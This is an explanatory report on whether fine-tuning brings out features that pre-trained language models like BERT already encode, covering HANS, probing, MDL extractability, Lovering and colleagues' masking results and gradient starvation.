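# Whether fine-tuning brings out features a pre-trained model already encodes, and when an easier feature hides a harder one

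## What does it mean for a model to encode a feature, and to use it?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained neural network on a smaller and more specific dataset. Developers use it to adapt a general language model to a particular job or to change unwanted behaviour. A feature is any property of the input that a model could base a decision on, such as "the verb agrees with its subject" or "the sentence contains the word *not*". The network often already encodes the feature that a task depends on, but after fine-tuning it may base its decisions on a cruder feature that happens to fit the same labels. This report covers which feature the model ends up using and what happens to the other.

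### From pre-training to fine-tuning

Pre-training comes first and needs no human labels. The network processes a very large amount of text and learns to predict parts of it from other parts. Most of the early experiments on this question examined BERT, which Google released in 2018. It learned to fill in masked words and to tell whether one sentence followed another in the source text. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) puts BERT's training corpus at 3.3 billion English words. The model is tiny by current standards, so analyzing it takes little compute.

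The network turns each word of the input into a vector, or list of numbers, and each layer computes new vectors from the previous layer's. These vectors are the model's activations, or internal representations. They depend on context, so the vector for "judge" in "the lawyer followed the judge" differs from the word's vector in "the judge followed the lawyer". During training, they come to contain whatever information helps to predict text, without anyone specifying it.

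Fine-tuning then adds a small output layer and continues training, usually for a few passes over a labelled dataset. It is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when the model is trained to reproduce labels or answers supplied with the data. A standard example is MNLI, a collection of more than 433,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must predict whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual method for BERT, in which the output layer takes the last-layer vector of a marker at the start of the input and picks one of the three labels. Trained this way, BERT gets about 84% of ordinary MNLI test pairs right.

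### The lawyer and the judge

When that model is given the premise "the lawyer followed the judge" and the hypothesis "the judge followed the lawyer", it answers "entailment". *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) uses this pair as an illustration. The measurements behind it come from *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), who suspected that models trained on MNLI follow a lexical-overlap heuristic, answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise.

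An ordinary test set does little to check such a suspicion, because it comes from the same source as the training set, where the heuristic and the correct rule mostly agree. Checking it requires a challenge set, a collection of test examples on which the suspected cue and the correct rule give different answers. McCoy and colleagues built one called HANS. It covers lexical overlap and two narrower versions of the same heuristic, with thirty sentence templates and a thousand examples from each. Half the templates support the heuristics and half contradict them. They chose the vocabulary so that any noun is a plausible subject for any verb, which means a model can't use plausibility to guess the answer. Every verb also occurs at least fifty times in the MNLI training data in the grammatical patterns that the test requires.

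BERT was nearly always right on pairs where the correct answer was "entailment". Its accuracy was 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, like the lawyer and the judge. Guessing would give about 50%, so a score of 0% suggests that BERT was systematically using the wrong rule. However, BERT did not rely on word matching alone, since it scored 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", and 49% when the hypothesis was a clause that followed "if" in the premise. Three linguists scored 97% on a sample of HANS. Crowd workers scored 76%, but their errors were split about equally between the two labels, so they were probably not using the same shortcut.

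The training data partly explain this. In MNLI, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 full-overlap examples that support the heuristic and 261 that contradict it, so the heuristic is right in about 90% of the cases where it applies. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not ("I don't care", "I care"), and a model can label those correctly with another crude rule, that a missing negation means contradiction. That leaves 128 of the 392,702 training examples, or roughly one in three thousand, to show that word order matters.

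Still, 128 is more than none, and BERT seemed to have what it needed to get them right.

### What the probes found

The evidence for that comes from probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations to test whether a feature can be read from them. In the notation of Belinkov's (2021) review, *Probing Classifiers*, the original model *f* maps an input *x* to an output, *f_l(x)* is the model's activations at layer *l*, and the probe *g* maps *f_l(x)* to a property *z*, such as part of speech. Experimenters train *g* and leave *f* frozen. If *g* does well on new sentences, the property is decodable from that layer.

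For the lawyer and the judge, the feature that matters is semantic role, or who followed whom. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) froze BERT and trained a small two-layer network, the probe, to name a phrase's role from BERT's vectors for that phrase and its verb. The probe received no other part of the sentence, so any information about the rest had to come through those vectors. It scored 91.3 with the smaller BERT model and 92.3 with the larger. Lovering and colleagues report this result as accuracy above 90%, but the figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of the probe's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found. For the core roles, roughly who acts and who or what is acted on, the smaller model's score was 93.6.

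Tenney and colleagues probed BERT before any fine-tuning and McCoy and colleagues tested it afterwards, so fine-tuning on MNLI might have erased the semantic roles. Merchant and colleagues found little sign of this. Their probe for semantic roles scored 92.87 on plain BERT and lost only 0.36 after fine-tuning on MNLI, less than the variation between one fine-tuning run and the next. However, the probe's sentences came from a different corpus, and they also found that fine-tuning changes a model's vectors less on unfamiliar text than on text like its training data. The loss on MNLI-style pairs could therefore be larger.

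Researchers who used probes kept finding detailed grammatical structure, but those who tested the same kind of model on challenge sets kept finding failures that no system with access to such structure should make. Lovering and colleagues asked why a model would prefer the weaker feature when a stronger one is available in its activations and fits the training labels better.

### Decodable, used, intended

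Part of the conflict comes from running three different claims together.

A feature is decodable if a probe can read it from the model's activations. A model uses the feature if removing or changing it causes the model's decisions to change. Whether the feature is the intended one depends on the task, and you can't settle that by measuring the model. Lovering and colleagues call the intended feature, which determines the correct label, the target feature. Any other feature that correlates with the label in the training data is a spurious feature, or shortcut, however well it predicts the label there.

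The findings on BERT are compatible once we distinguish encoding a feature from using it. Semantic roles are decodable, and the right answer depends on them when subject and object trade places, but the fine-tuned model does not use them in those cases. It seems to rely on word overlap, a spurious feature. Overlap must also be encoded in the activations in some form, or it could not affect the output.

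Belinkov recounts that researchers took good probe scores as a sign of several different things, and sometimes as an explanation of how the model does its original task. The method doesn't justify that explanation, because the probe isn't given the output of *f* and has no effect on *f*.

### What a probe's success does not prove

A high score from a powerful probe may be weak evidence of what the model encodes, because the probe may have learned the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained probes to predict it, which they could do only by memorising the tags. On ELMo, a pre-trained model slightly older than BERT, a small neural-network probe scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags. A linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a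 vector, scored about the same on the real task (97.2%) but 71.2% on the random tags.

This worry applies to the result on semantic roles, because Tenney and colleagues used a neural-network probe. But they also ran the same kind of probe on BERT's context-free word vectors, where it could memorise words just as freely, and it scored 75.4. Merchant and colleagues found that a BERT with random weights scored about 15 points below the trained model. Both comparisons suggest that most of the 90% is easy to get and that pre-training supplies the last fifteen points or so, which are the ones that matter when the same words appear in a different order.

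A feature can also be decodable even when it doesn't help the model with its task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained models on data in which a property such as verb tense had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes recovered the property from these models about as well as from models whose task required it.

The most direct way to test whether a model uses a feature is to remove it and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this for BERT's word predictions in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from the vectors, projected out the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new classifiers until none did better than always guessing the most common value. Then they passed the cleaned vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer. Removing coarse part-of-speech information cut accuracy from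 94% to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. Removing information about where phrases begin left accuracy almost unchanged, at 94.2% compared with 94.0% before, even though a probe could find the start of a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for the best constant guess.

The method removes only what a linear classifier can find. It also intervenes at only one point in the network, so the model may well use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. Still, the method shows that a feature can be decodable at a point where the model doesn't use it.

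A probe's failure to find a pattern is also inconclusive. Tenney, Das and Pavlick point out that a pattern may be present even when their probe does not detect it. Newer tools have not resolved these problems. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still ask their field to think carefully about what can be concluded from the mere presence of information.

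### Two candidate answers

If BERT encoded semantic roles and MNLI offered at least some reason to use them, one explanation of fine-tuning is that it brings out what the model already encodes. On this view, the model develops its abilities mainly in pre-training, and a modest labelled dataset only has to indicate which one to use. Some abilities do appear after very light training. MNLI would then have failed because it indicated the right ability poorly. McCoy and colleagues lean towards this view. They thought it unlikely that so small a dataset had changed what BERT could represent, and concluded that MNLI "did not make it clear how that information applies to inference".

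The other answer is that fine-tuning leads a model to rely on whichever feature fits the labels most easily, even when the model already encodes a better one. How easily the model can pick up each feature then matters, and a probe might measure this if we consider how quickly it learns as well as how well it scores. Lovering and colleagues use probes as a guide to a model's inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some generalisations to others when the data allow several. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* that measuring this bias should be the purpose of probing.

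In a further experiment, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the MNLI training data, an increase of about 8%, and retrained BERT. It then did very well on HANS with no loss on MNLI (84.4% against 84.1%), and it also improved on a separate set of comparative sentences with different vocabulary. This suggests that BERT already had the ability and needed only the right examples to use it. But when they left some sentence types out of the added examples and tested on those, BERT handled some, such as sentences that open with an adverb, and failed on others. It scored 0% on passive sentences whose hypothesis did follow. The added examples still included many passives labelled as non-entailment, and BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means no entailment.

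## What predicts which feature a fine-tuned model will use?

Lovering and colleagues (ICLR 2021) proposed that two quantities together predict which feature a fine-tuned model will use. One is how easily the model can learn the target feature compared with the spurious one. The other is the evidence, meaning the share of the fine-tuning data in which the spurious feature gives the wrong answer. The model should need many such examples to stop using the spurious feature if the target feature is much harder to learn, and few or none if the target feature is easier.

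### Four kinds of example

The setting is simpler than MNLI. It has two labels, 1 and 0, one target feature *t* that always matches the label, and one spurious feature *s*. Every example falls into one of four groups, depending on which features are present.

In one of their tasks, for example, the model must judge whether a sentence containing "ever", a negative polarity item, is grammatical. English speakers accept such words only within the scope of a negation or a similar expression, so "no girl ever played" is acceptable but "a girl ever played" is not. The target feature is whether "ever" is in a position that allows it, and the spurious feature is whether the sentence contains "no" or "not" anywhere.

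| Group | Target | Spurious | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | present | present | 1 | No student who was wrong ever resigned. |
| neither | absent | absent | 0 | The student who was wrong ever resigned. |
| s-only | absent | present | 0 | The student who was not wrong ever resigned. |
| t-only | present | absent | 1 | Few students who were wrong ever resigned. |

Lovering and colleagues used sentences like the first three. They had no t-only sentences for this task, so the one shown is just an illustration. In the s-only sentence, "not" belongs to the clause about being wrong and doesn't make "ever" grammatical, so a model has to track the structure of the sentence to reject it.

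The experiments start from a training set that is half "both" examples and half "neither" examples. The two features always occur together in this set, so a model that just looks for "no" or "not" gets every label right. S-only examples are then added. The measure of evidence is the s-only rate, which is the fraction of the training set that is s-only. After training, the model is tested on new s-only examples. A model that follows the shortcut labels all of these 1, so its s-only error is 100%.

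The 261 MNLI pairs that McCoy and colleagues found to contradict the overlap heuristic amount to an s-only rate of about 0.07%.

S-only examples rule out the shortcut alone as the rule. But a model that answers 1 only when *both* features are present also fits the "both", "neither" and s-only examples. Only t-only examples can distinguish that rule from the correct one.

### Measuring how easily a model learns a feature

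The models could learn nearly all the features with high accuracy when trained on one at a time. Lovering and colleagues report that this probe accuracy did not predict which feature a model would later use, so they needed to measure how hard each feature was to learn.

For this they used minimum description length (MDL), which Voita and Titov (2020) introduced to probing in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Suppose Alice has a list of sentences with their labels, Bob has only the sentences, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a classifier that gives the correct label a probability *p*, an efficient code needs −log₂ *p* bits to send that label. The label takes 0.014 bits when the classifier is confident and right (*p* = 0.99), 1 bit when it is guessing evenly between two labels (*p* = 0.5), and 6.6 bits when it is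 confident and wrong (*p* = 0.01).

At the start Bob has no trained classifier, so the two of them train one as they go. This is the online, or prequential, code:

1. Alice sends a first block of labels without any classifier. With two possible labels, each costs 1 bit.
2. Alice and Bob each train a classifier on that block. They have agreed on the architecture, the learning algorithm and the random seed, so they end up with the same one.
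3. Alice uses this classifier to encode the next block.
4. Both train again on everything sent so far, and they repeat the process until Bob has all the labels.

The description length is the total number of bits:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p(labels in block i + 1 | their inputs, θᵢ)

Here K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first block, and θᵢ stands for the classifier's parameters after training on the first i blocks.

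An invented example with 1,000 labels shows what the total captures. Each column gives the bits that Alice needs for one feature.

| Labels sent | Quickly learned feature | Slowly learned feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 100 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 5 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 2 | 150 |
| 401–800 | 1 | 180 |
| 801–1,000 | 1 | 30 |
| Total | 109 | 550 |

The first 100 labels take 100 bits to encode for either feature. The classifier then learns one feature almost at once, and the remaining 900 labels take only 9 bits. It learns the other feature more slowly, and those 900 labels take 450 bits. By the last block it predicts the slow feature fairly well too, at 0.15 bits per label, which corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about 90%. With more data the two accuracies might become almost equal, but the slow feature would still have a larger total because of the early blocks. The total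 is closely related to the area under a learning curve.

A low MDL means high extractability. Relative extractability is the ratio MDL(*s*)/MDL(*t*). If the quick feature in the example is the shortcut and the slow one is the target, the ratio is 109/550, or about 0.2. A ratio above 1 means the target is easier to learn than the shortcut.

Voita and Titov had good evidence that this measure picks up something that accuracy misses. They tested it on Hewitt and Liang's random word tags, which a probe can only memorise. On the context-free bottom layer of ELMo, their probe was more accurate on the random tags than on real parts of speech (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the parts of speech took 173. Across ten probe settings on that layer, accuracy gave the wrong ordering in eight, while MDL gave the right one every time. MDL also showed a wider gap between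 a trained ELMo and one with random weights. For semantic roles on the next layer up, accuracy was 91.9% for the trained model and 84.4% for the random one, while the code lengths were 212 and 365 kilobits.

The variational code is an alternative to the online code, and its length explicitly includes the bits needed to send the classifier's weights. Voita and Titov found that the two codes agreed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) nevertheless favours the online code, citing earlier work in which the variational code often gave loose estimates and the online code tracked generalisation better.

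*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) shows that MDL can favour different representations at different dataset sizes. A ratio between two features can also change with dataset size. In the invented example, it falls from 1 after the first 100 labels to 0.55 after 200 and 0.2 after 1,000. A ratio therefore applies only to a particular model, pair of features and dataset size.

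### A test on strings of numbers

Lovering and colleagues first tested the hypothesis on artificial data, where they could control which features were present. The inputs were sequences of ten numbers from a vocabulary of 50,000. The model was a small LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time, with no pre-training. They began with 200,000 sequences, half "both" and half "neither", and replaced 0% to 50% of them with s-only sequences. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2, and they paired it with four target features.

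| Target feature | MDL(*t*), kilobits | MDL(*s*), kilobits | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number 1 occurs | 0.29 | 0.36 | 1.26 |
| The sequence begins with a duplicate | 176 | 0.42 | 0.002 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 242 | 0.37 | 0.001 |
| The first number equals the last | 398 | 0.37 | 0.001 |

When the target was whether the sequence contained a 1, the LSTM made no errors on any group once the s-only rate reached 0.1%, or 200 sequences out of 200,000. This included t-only sequences, which were absent from its training data. When the target was whether the first number equaled the last, the LSTM kept making errors even when s-only sequences made up a large part of the training data.

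Two of the targets have MDL values above 200 kilobits, which is all Alice would need to send the 200,000 binary labels with no classifier. Lovering and colleagues traced this to overfitting. A classifier trained on a very small early block becomes confident about patterns that aren't there, and each confident mistake adds several bits. The MDL of 398 kilobits therefore shows that the feature is very hard for this network, but its exact size isn't very informative.

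The results at the hard end of the range also have two possible explanations. The shortcut may have hidden a feature that the LSTM could have used, or the LSTM may never have learned the feature properly. Lovering and colleagues note that all the models eventually did well on "both" sequences but not on t-only ones. Success on "both" sequences doesn't show that a model detects the target, because those sequences also contain the number 2. Three of the targets are hundreds of times harder than the shortcut and the other is about as easy, so the test provides little evidence about targets of intermediate difficulty. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that more features with a wider spread would have made the result more solid.

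### A test on English sentences

The second test used pre-trained models and sentences generated from simple grammars, and it covers that middle range better. All the tasks asked whether a sentence was grammatical, and the target features came from three areas of English grammar:

- **Agreement:** the verb must match its subject in number, even when another noun stands between them.
- **Negative polarity:** "ever" and similar words must stand in a position that allows them.
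- **Filler-gap dependencies:** a verb such as "recognize" may lack an object only if a word like "what" supplies it, as in "I know what you recognized".

They combined these with spurious features such as sentence length, tense, particular words, or whether certain nouns were singular. This gave 20 feature pairs: seven for agreement, four for negative polarity and nine for filler-gap sentences. For each pair they fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa (a model closely based on BERT), GPT-2 and T5, starting from 2,000 training examples. They used s-only rates of 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, with three random seeds each.

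For the pair in which "no" or "not" is the shortcut for "ever", Lovering and colleagues first measure the two features separately. To get MDL(*s*), they train BERT to separate s-only sentences ("The student who was not wrong ever resigned") from "neither" sentences ("The student who was wrong ever resigned"). The target is absent from both groups, so only the negation word can help. To get MDL(*t*), they train a fresh copy to separate s-only sentences from "both" sentences ("No student who was wrong ever resigned"). All of these sentences contain a negation word, so only its position can help. The MDL is 46 bits for the shortcut and 225 for the target, a ratio of 0.2. With a ratio this low, BERT should need a good deal of evidence to stop using the shortcut.

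Next they fine-tune BERT on the grammar task itself. At a 0% rate, BERT sees 1,000 sentences like "No student who was wrong ever resigned" and 1,000 like "The student who was wrong ever resigned", and either feature explains all the labels. At 0.1%, the training data include about two sentences like "The student who was not wrong ever resigned". At each rate, they test the model on 1,000 new sentences from each of the three groups. The lowest rate at which its F-score passes 0.99 is the amount of evidence BERT needs for this pair.

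They then used Spearman's rank correlation to test whether pairs with a lower ratio needed more evidence. This measure compares only the two orderings and would be −1 if a higher ratio always went with less evidence. In an earlier version of the paper, the correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2.

The figures in the revised version differ somewhat from those the reviewers saw. The earlier analysis covered all 20 pairs, but two of the spurious features turned out to be very hard for the models to learn even alone, so Lovering and colleagues left out any pair for which a model failed to reach 90% accuracy on each feature in isolation. They also changed the main measure to the average F-score across all s-only rates and test groups, which is simpler and should be *higher* when the target is relatively easy.

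| Model | Evidence needed, earlier version | Evidence needed, revised version | Average F-score, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.79 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.71 | 0.83 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.55 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.29 | 0.73 |

The pattern is almost unchanged for BERT and RoBERTa. For GPT-2, the correlation with the evidence needed weakened to −0.29, which is not marked as significant, but the correlation with the average score is strong. This is probably partly because the evidence needed can take only seven values, which means many pairs tie and a few pairs can change the result a lot. The average score uses more of the data and is the better measure.

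The ratio of the two features' MDLs isn't always the best predictor. For T5, the MDL of the target alone correlated more strongly with the average score (−0.91) than the ratio did (0.57). For RoBERTa, the MDL of the shortcut alone did almost as well as the ratio (0.80 against 0.83). The ratio was clearly better than either MDL alone only for BERT and GPT-2. T5 also needed more counterexamples than BERT overall, but Lovering and colleagues are wary of drawing conclusions from this because they gave T5 a classification layer instead of having it output text as it did in pre-training.

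The baseline was an LSTM trained on GloVe vectors, which assign each word a single vector whatever its context. It learned the task for only 11 of the 20 pairs, and for most of those it needed an s-only rate of 50%. The pre-trained models eventually solved all 20. Pre-training evidently helped more with some features than with others.

### One feature may hide the other

All four pre-trained models could learn almost every target feature when no other feature competed with it, but they often failed to use the target when an easier feature fitted most of the labels. Lovering and colleagues conclude that when one feature is much more extractable than another, it "may hide the other". This is masking, in which a model doesn't use a useful feature because an easier one already fits the training labels.

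So fine-tuning may not bring out a feature that the task needs, even if a probe can read that feature from the model's activations. On this account, fine-tuning works well mainly when the feature is already easy enough to extract after pre-training, though developers usually assume that it helps by teaching the model features relevant to the task. Lovering and colleagues suggest that a feature is easy enough if the model can extract it as readily as surface features of the text, such as which words occur. BERT's high probe scores for semantic roles don't show that those roles meet this standard, because word overlap may be far easier to extract.

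The same account predicts that models will sometimes learn the target even when nothing in the training data favours it over the shortcut, and they do. When the target was easier than the shortcut, the models learned to classify s-only sentences correctly at an s-only rate of 0%. One of the pairs on which BERT had a high ratio comes from the agreement task, where the shortcut was that the verb agrees with the nearest noun. In "the teacher of the lawyers know the handyman", the verb agrees with "lawyers" but not with its subject. This shortcut looks simpler than real agreement, but it took 305 bits for BERT, compared with 113 for real agreement. BERT had presumably learned to track subjects while predicting words in ordinary text, where verbs agree with their subjects and only sometimes with the nearest noun. How easy a feature is therefore depends on the model and its pre-training, and people's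 intuitions about it can be wrong.

This is a plausible explanation of the lawyer and judge example, though nobody has tested it in this form on MNLI. Word overlap is presumably much easier for BERT than semantic roles, and MNLI's s-only rate of 0.07% is lower than any rate above zero in these experiments. But Lovering and colleagues did not measure either feature's MDL on MNLI. MNLI also has three labels, many shortcuts at once, and plenty of entailment pairs without full word overlap, which count as t-only examples.

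### How far the evidence goes

The result is a correlation, as Lovering and colleagues acknowledge. They compared different features with different ratios, rather than making one feature easier to extract and testing whether the model then used it more. Some other difference between the features could therefore drive both the MDL and the outcome. The 20 pairs are also not fully independent, since they come from three areas of grammar and reuse the same few shortcuts. A more direct test would first train the model on an intermediate task, such as parsing, that makes the target feature easier to extract, and then fine-tune it as before.

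They also say a model "uses" a feature if its predictions are consistent with that feature, which is a weaker sense of the word than an experiment that removes the feature would support. Because the test sentences separate the two features, a high s-only error is strong evidence that a model is relying on the shortcut or something very like it, but it doesn't show what is happening inside the network.

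A more serious worry is how MDL was measured. Voita and Titov froze the pre-trained model, as is usual in probing, but Lovering and colleagues let the whole network change while it learned each feature. Their MDL therefore measures how fast the network can learn a feature through a kind of fine-tuning, which can change its activations, so a feature could score well without being easy to read from the original activations. One might object that they used fine-tuning to predict fine-tuning, and that the correlation was bound to appear.

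To reduce its s-only error, a model has to tell s-only sentences from "both" sentences, which is the task Lovering and colleagues used to measure MDL(*t*). A model that learns this distinction slowly will need more examples of it, with or without a competing shortcut. This may be why the target's MDL alone predicted T5's behaviour so well.

But the objection doesn't apply to the runs with an s-only rate of 0%. In those runs, all 2,000 training examples show the target feature as present or absent, and the shortcut fits them equally well. If the model then fails on s-only sentences, it has learned another rule that fits the training data, and a shortage of examples of the target can't be the reason. Measuring how quickly a model learns each feature alone doesn't guarantee which rule it will use when both fit. A network could in principle learn both features and weigh them equally, or learn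 the easier one first and switch to the other later. The finding that the speed of learning each feature alone is related to the choice between them therefore tells us about competition between features, and a developer could use it to make a forecast before fine-tuning on the actual task.

The shortage of t-only examples also meant that Lovering and colleagues had to estimate MDL(*t*) indirectly in the language test, by comparing s-only with "both" sentences. This seems to be a minor problem, because the direct and indirect methods put the four targets in the same order on the number sequences, where they could use both. The direct method gave 0.34, 194, 249 and 607 kilobits.

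The lack of t-only test sentences, which have the target feature without the shortcut, is harder to make up for. A model that solves the language test may have learned the target feature, or it may require the target and the shortcut together, and results on "both", "neither" and s-only sentences don't distinguish these possibilities. Lovering and colleagues explain that t-only sentences are sometimes impossible to write. "Ever" always needs a trigger, so a sentence that avoids "no" and "not" has to contain another telltale word, such as "few". For other pairs, t-only sentences seem easier to write. When the shortcut is a main verb in the past tense, "I know what he recognized yesterday" is grammatical and lacks the shortcut. Lovering and colleagues concede that t-only examples were feasible for the agreement tasks and would have strengthened their case.

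The models were also small and the sentences artificial. Lovering and colleagues point to concurrent work by Warstadt and colleagues on how RoBERTa's preferences change with the amount of pre-training. A later replication used reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning. S-only examples, used here for measurement, are also a common remedy for shortcuts. The correlations don't explain how an easier feature hides a harder one, since a harder feature that fits every label should still reduce the training error wherever the easier one fails.

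## Why does training settle on the easier feature?

A network learns all its features from the same error signal. Gradient descent, the standard training method, compares the network's output with the correct label and changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error. A feature that the network learns early removes some of that error, which leaves less for learning other features. If the early feature fits every label, it can remove all the error, and a second feature that fits the labels equally well stays mostly unused.

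### Two features, one error

A model with two weights is enough to show this. The example is an illustration with invented numbers, and it leaves out a good deal that matters in real networks. The label *y* is +1 or −1, and so are an easy feature *s* and a hard feature *t*. At first both equal the label in every example. The easy feature has scale 3 and the hard one scale 1, so the output is

f = 3us + vt

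with weights *u* and *v* that start at zero. Scale stands in here for whatever makes a feature easy to learn.

Training reduces the squared loss, ½(y − f)². Let *a* = 3*u* be the easy feature's contribution to the output and *b* = *v* the hard feature's. The remaining error is then 1 − a − b, and with very small training steps the contributions grow at these rates:

da/dτ = 9(1 − a − b)

db/dτ = 1 − a − b

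Here τ is training time. The easy feature's scale counts twice (3 × 3 = 9), because a larger input increases the weight's gradient and also gives each change in the weight a larger effect on the output. The same error drives both contributions, so *a* is always nine times *b*. Training stops when they add up to 1, at a = 0.9 and b = 0.1.

The model now fits the training data perfectly. But if the label is +1 and the easy feature is −1, the output is −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, so the model is wrong whenever the two features conflict. Further training on the same data changes nothing, because there is no error left. If the hard feature had been the only one, *b* would have reached 1.

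### When the easy feature is sometimes wrong

Suppose the easy feature now contradicts the label in a share *p* of the examples, while the hard feature is still always right. The average of *s* times *y* falls from 1 to m = 1 − 2p, and the rates become

da/dτ = 9(m − a − mb)

db/dτ = 1 − ma − b

Both rates are zero only at a = 0 and b = 1. So if there are any counterexamples at all, the model eventually uses the hard feature alone. To find out how long that takes, we need the eigenvalues of the matrix of coefficients, which has 9 and 9m in its first row and m and 1 in its second. They add up to 10 and their product is 9(1 − m²) = 36p(1 − p), so they are

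5 ± √(25 − 36p(1 − p))

Each eigenvalue is the rate at which one combination of *a* and *b* approaches its final value. Its reciprocal is the time needed to close about 63% of the gap.

| Share of counterexamples | Scale of hard feature | Fast phase | Slow correction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.10 | never ends | – |
| 1% | 1 | 0.10 | 28 | about 280 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.10 | 3.0 | about 29 |
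| 1% | 2 | 0.08 | 9.0 | about 117 |

At p = 1%, the fast phase takes the model to about a = 0.89 and b = 0.10, almost exactly where it would be with no counterexamples. The slow correction then takes about 280 times as long as the fast phase, and the model starts to get the counterexamples right only after about 160 times the length of the fast phase. If fine-tuning ends before then, the model behaves as if there had been no counterexamples. At p = 10%, the correction takes only about 29 times as long as the fast phase.

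Doubling the hard feature's scale at p = 1% cuts the correction time roughly threefold, from 28 to 9. Lovering and colleagues found that evidence and relative extractability predict a model's choice of feature. Both therefore matter in this model too, because they set the speed of the correction. Masking here is permanent only when there are no counterexamples. Otherwise, whether it lasts depends on the length of training and the contents of the data.

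A higher learning rate doesn't help much, because the steps have to be small enough to keep the fast phase stable. Plain gradient descent therefore needs well over a hundred steps for the slow correction at p = 1%. A different optimizer might do better. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that gradient descent on a two-layer linear network with small starting weights learns the strongest component of the task first and then the weaker ones in turn, each taking a time proportional to 1/strength. Spectral gradient descent, a simplified form of the Muon optimizer, doesn't follow this order and learns the components more evenly. But the paper cites earlier work suggesting that faster learning can come with more reliance on spurious features.

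### Exceptions that the model can memorise

The two-weight model can fit the counterexamples only by using the hard feature. A large network can instead keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) explains when this solution needs smaller weights. It studies the linear classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin, which gradient descent eventually reaches on separable data. On images of handwritten digits, this classifier needed larger weights when it had more examples to separate. It can therefore keep its weights small by using the shortcut for most examples and fitting only the few exceptions by other means. In that case longer training won't remove the shortcut, even though the target feature predicts every label.

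The number of examples matters as well as the share of exceptions. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a two-part message, which first describes a rule and then corrects the labels that the rule gets wrong. The rule is described only once, while the corrections take more bits as the dataset grows. Suppose the target rule takes 400 bits more to describe than the shortcut. If the shortcut is wrong 1% of the time, correcting it takes about 0.08 bits per label, so the target rule gives the shorter message after about 5,000 examples. If the shortcut is wrong 10% of the time, correcting it takes 0.47 bits per label, and the target rule gives the shorter message after about 850. On a partly synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved from simple to complex features along the path that this account predicts.

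### Gradient starvation

Classifiers such as fine-tuned BERT normally minimise cross-entropy instead of squared error. With two labels, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−yf)), and the error signal from an example is 1/(1 + e^(yf)), which is one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label. This signal falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.01 once that probability reaches 99%. An example that the easy feature already lets the model classify correctly with this confidence provides about a fiftieth of its original signal.

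*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) gave a general definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained model's response to the second. This happens in the two-weight model, where the hard feature ends up contributing 0.5 if both features have scale 1, but only 0.1 if the easy feature's scale is raised to 3.

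They prove that starvation occurs under cross-entropy when two features differ in strength and the training data make learning one affect learning the other. The proof covers two labels and two features, and it assumes lazy training, in which a very wide network hardly changes its internal features and mainly learns how to weight them. A "feature" in this theory is a mathematical direction in the network's response to its training data, and it may not match anything a person would name, such as word overlap.

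Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thought experiment from earlier work, in which a network learns from a chess book that marks the best moves with red arrows. Once the network follows the arrows, it makes no errors on the book, so nothing pushes it to learn chess. They see no harm in the network learning the arrows, only in its failing to learn the game as well, although the book contains what it needs. Starvation can also be useful when the dominant feature is reliable, because it keeps the model from fitting weaker patterns that are just noise.

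They also tested the explanation by penalising large outputs instead of large weights, which limits the model's confidence so that some error signal remains. They tried a version of this method on celebrity photographs, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training set. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The method needs no information about which feature is the shortcut, so this is fairly good evidence for starvation. But this version had four settings to tune, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the original failure was due to starvation.

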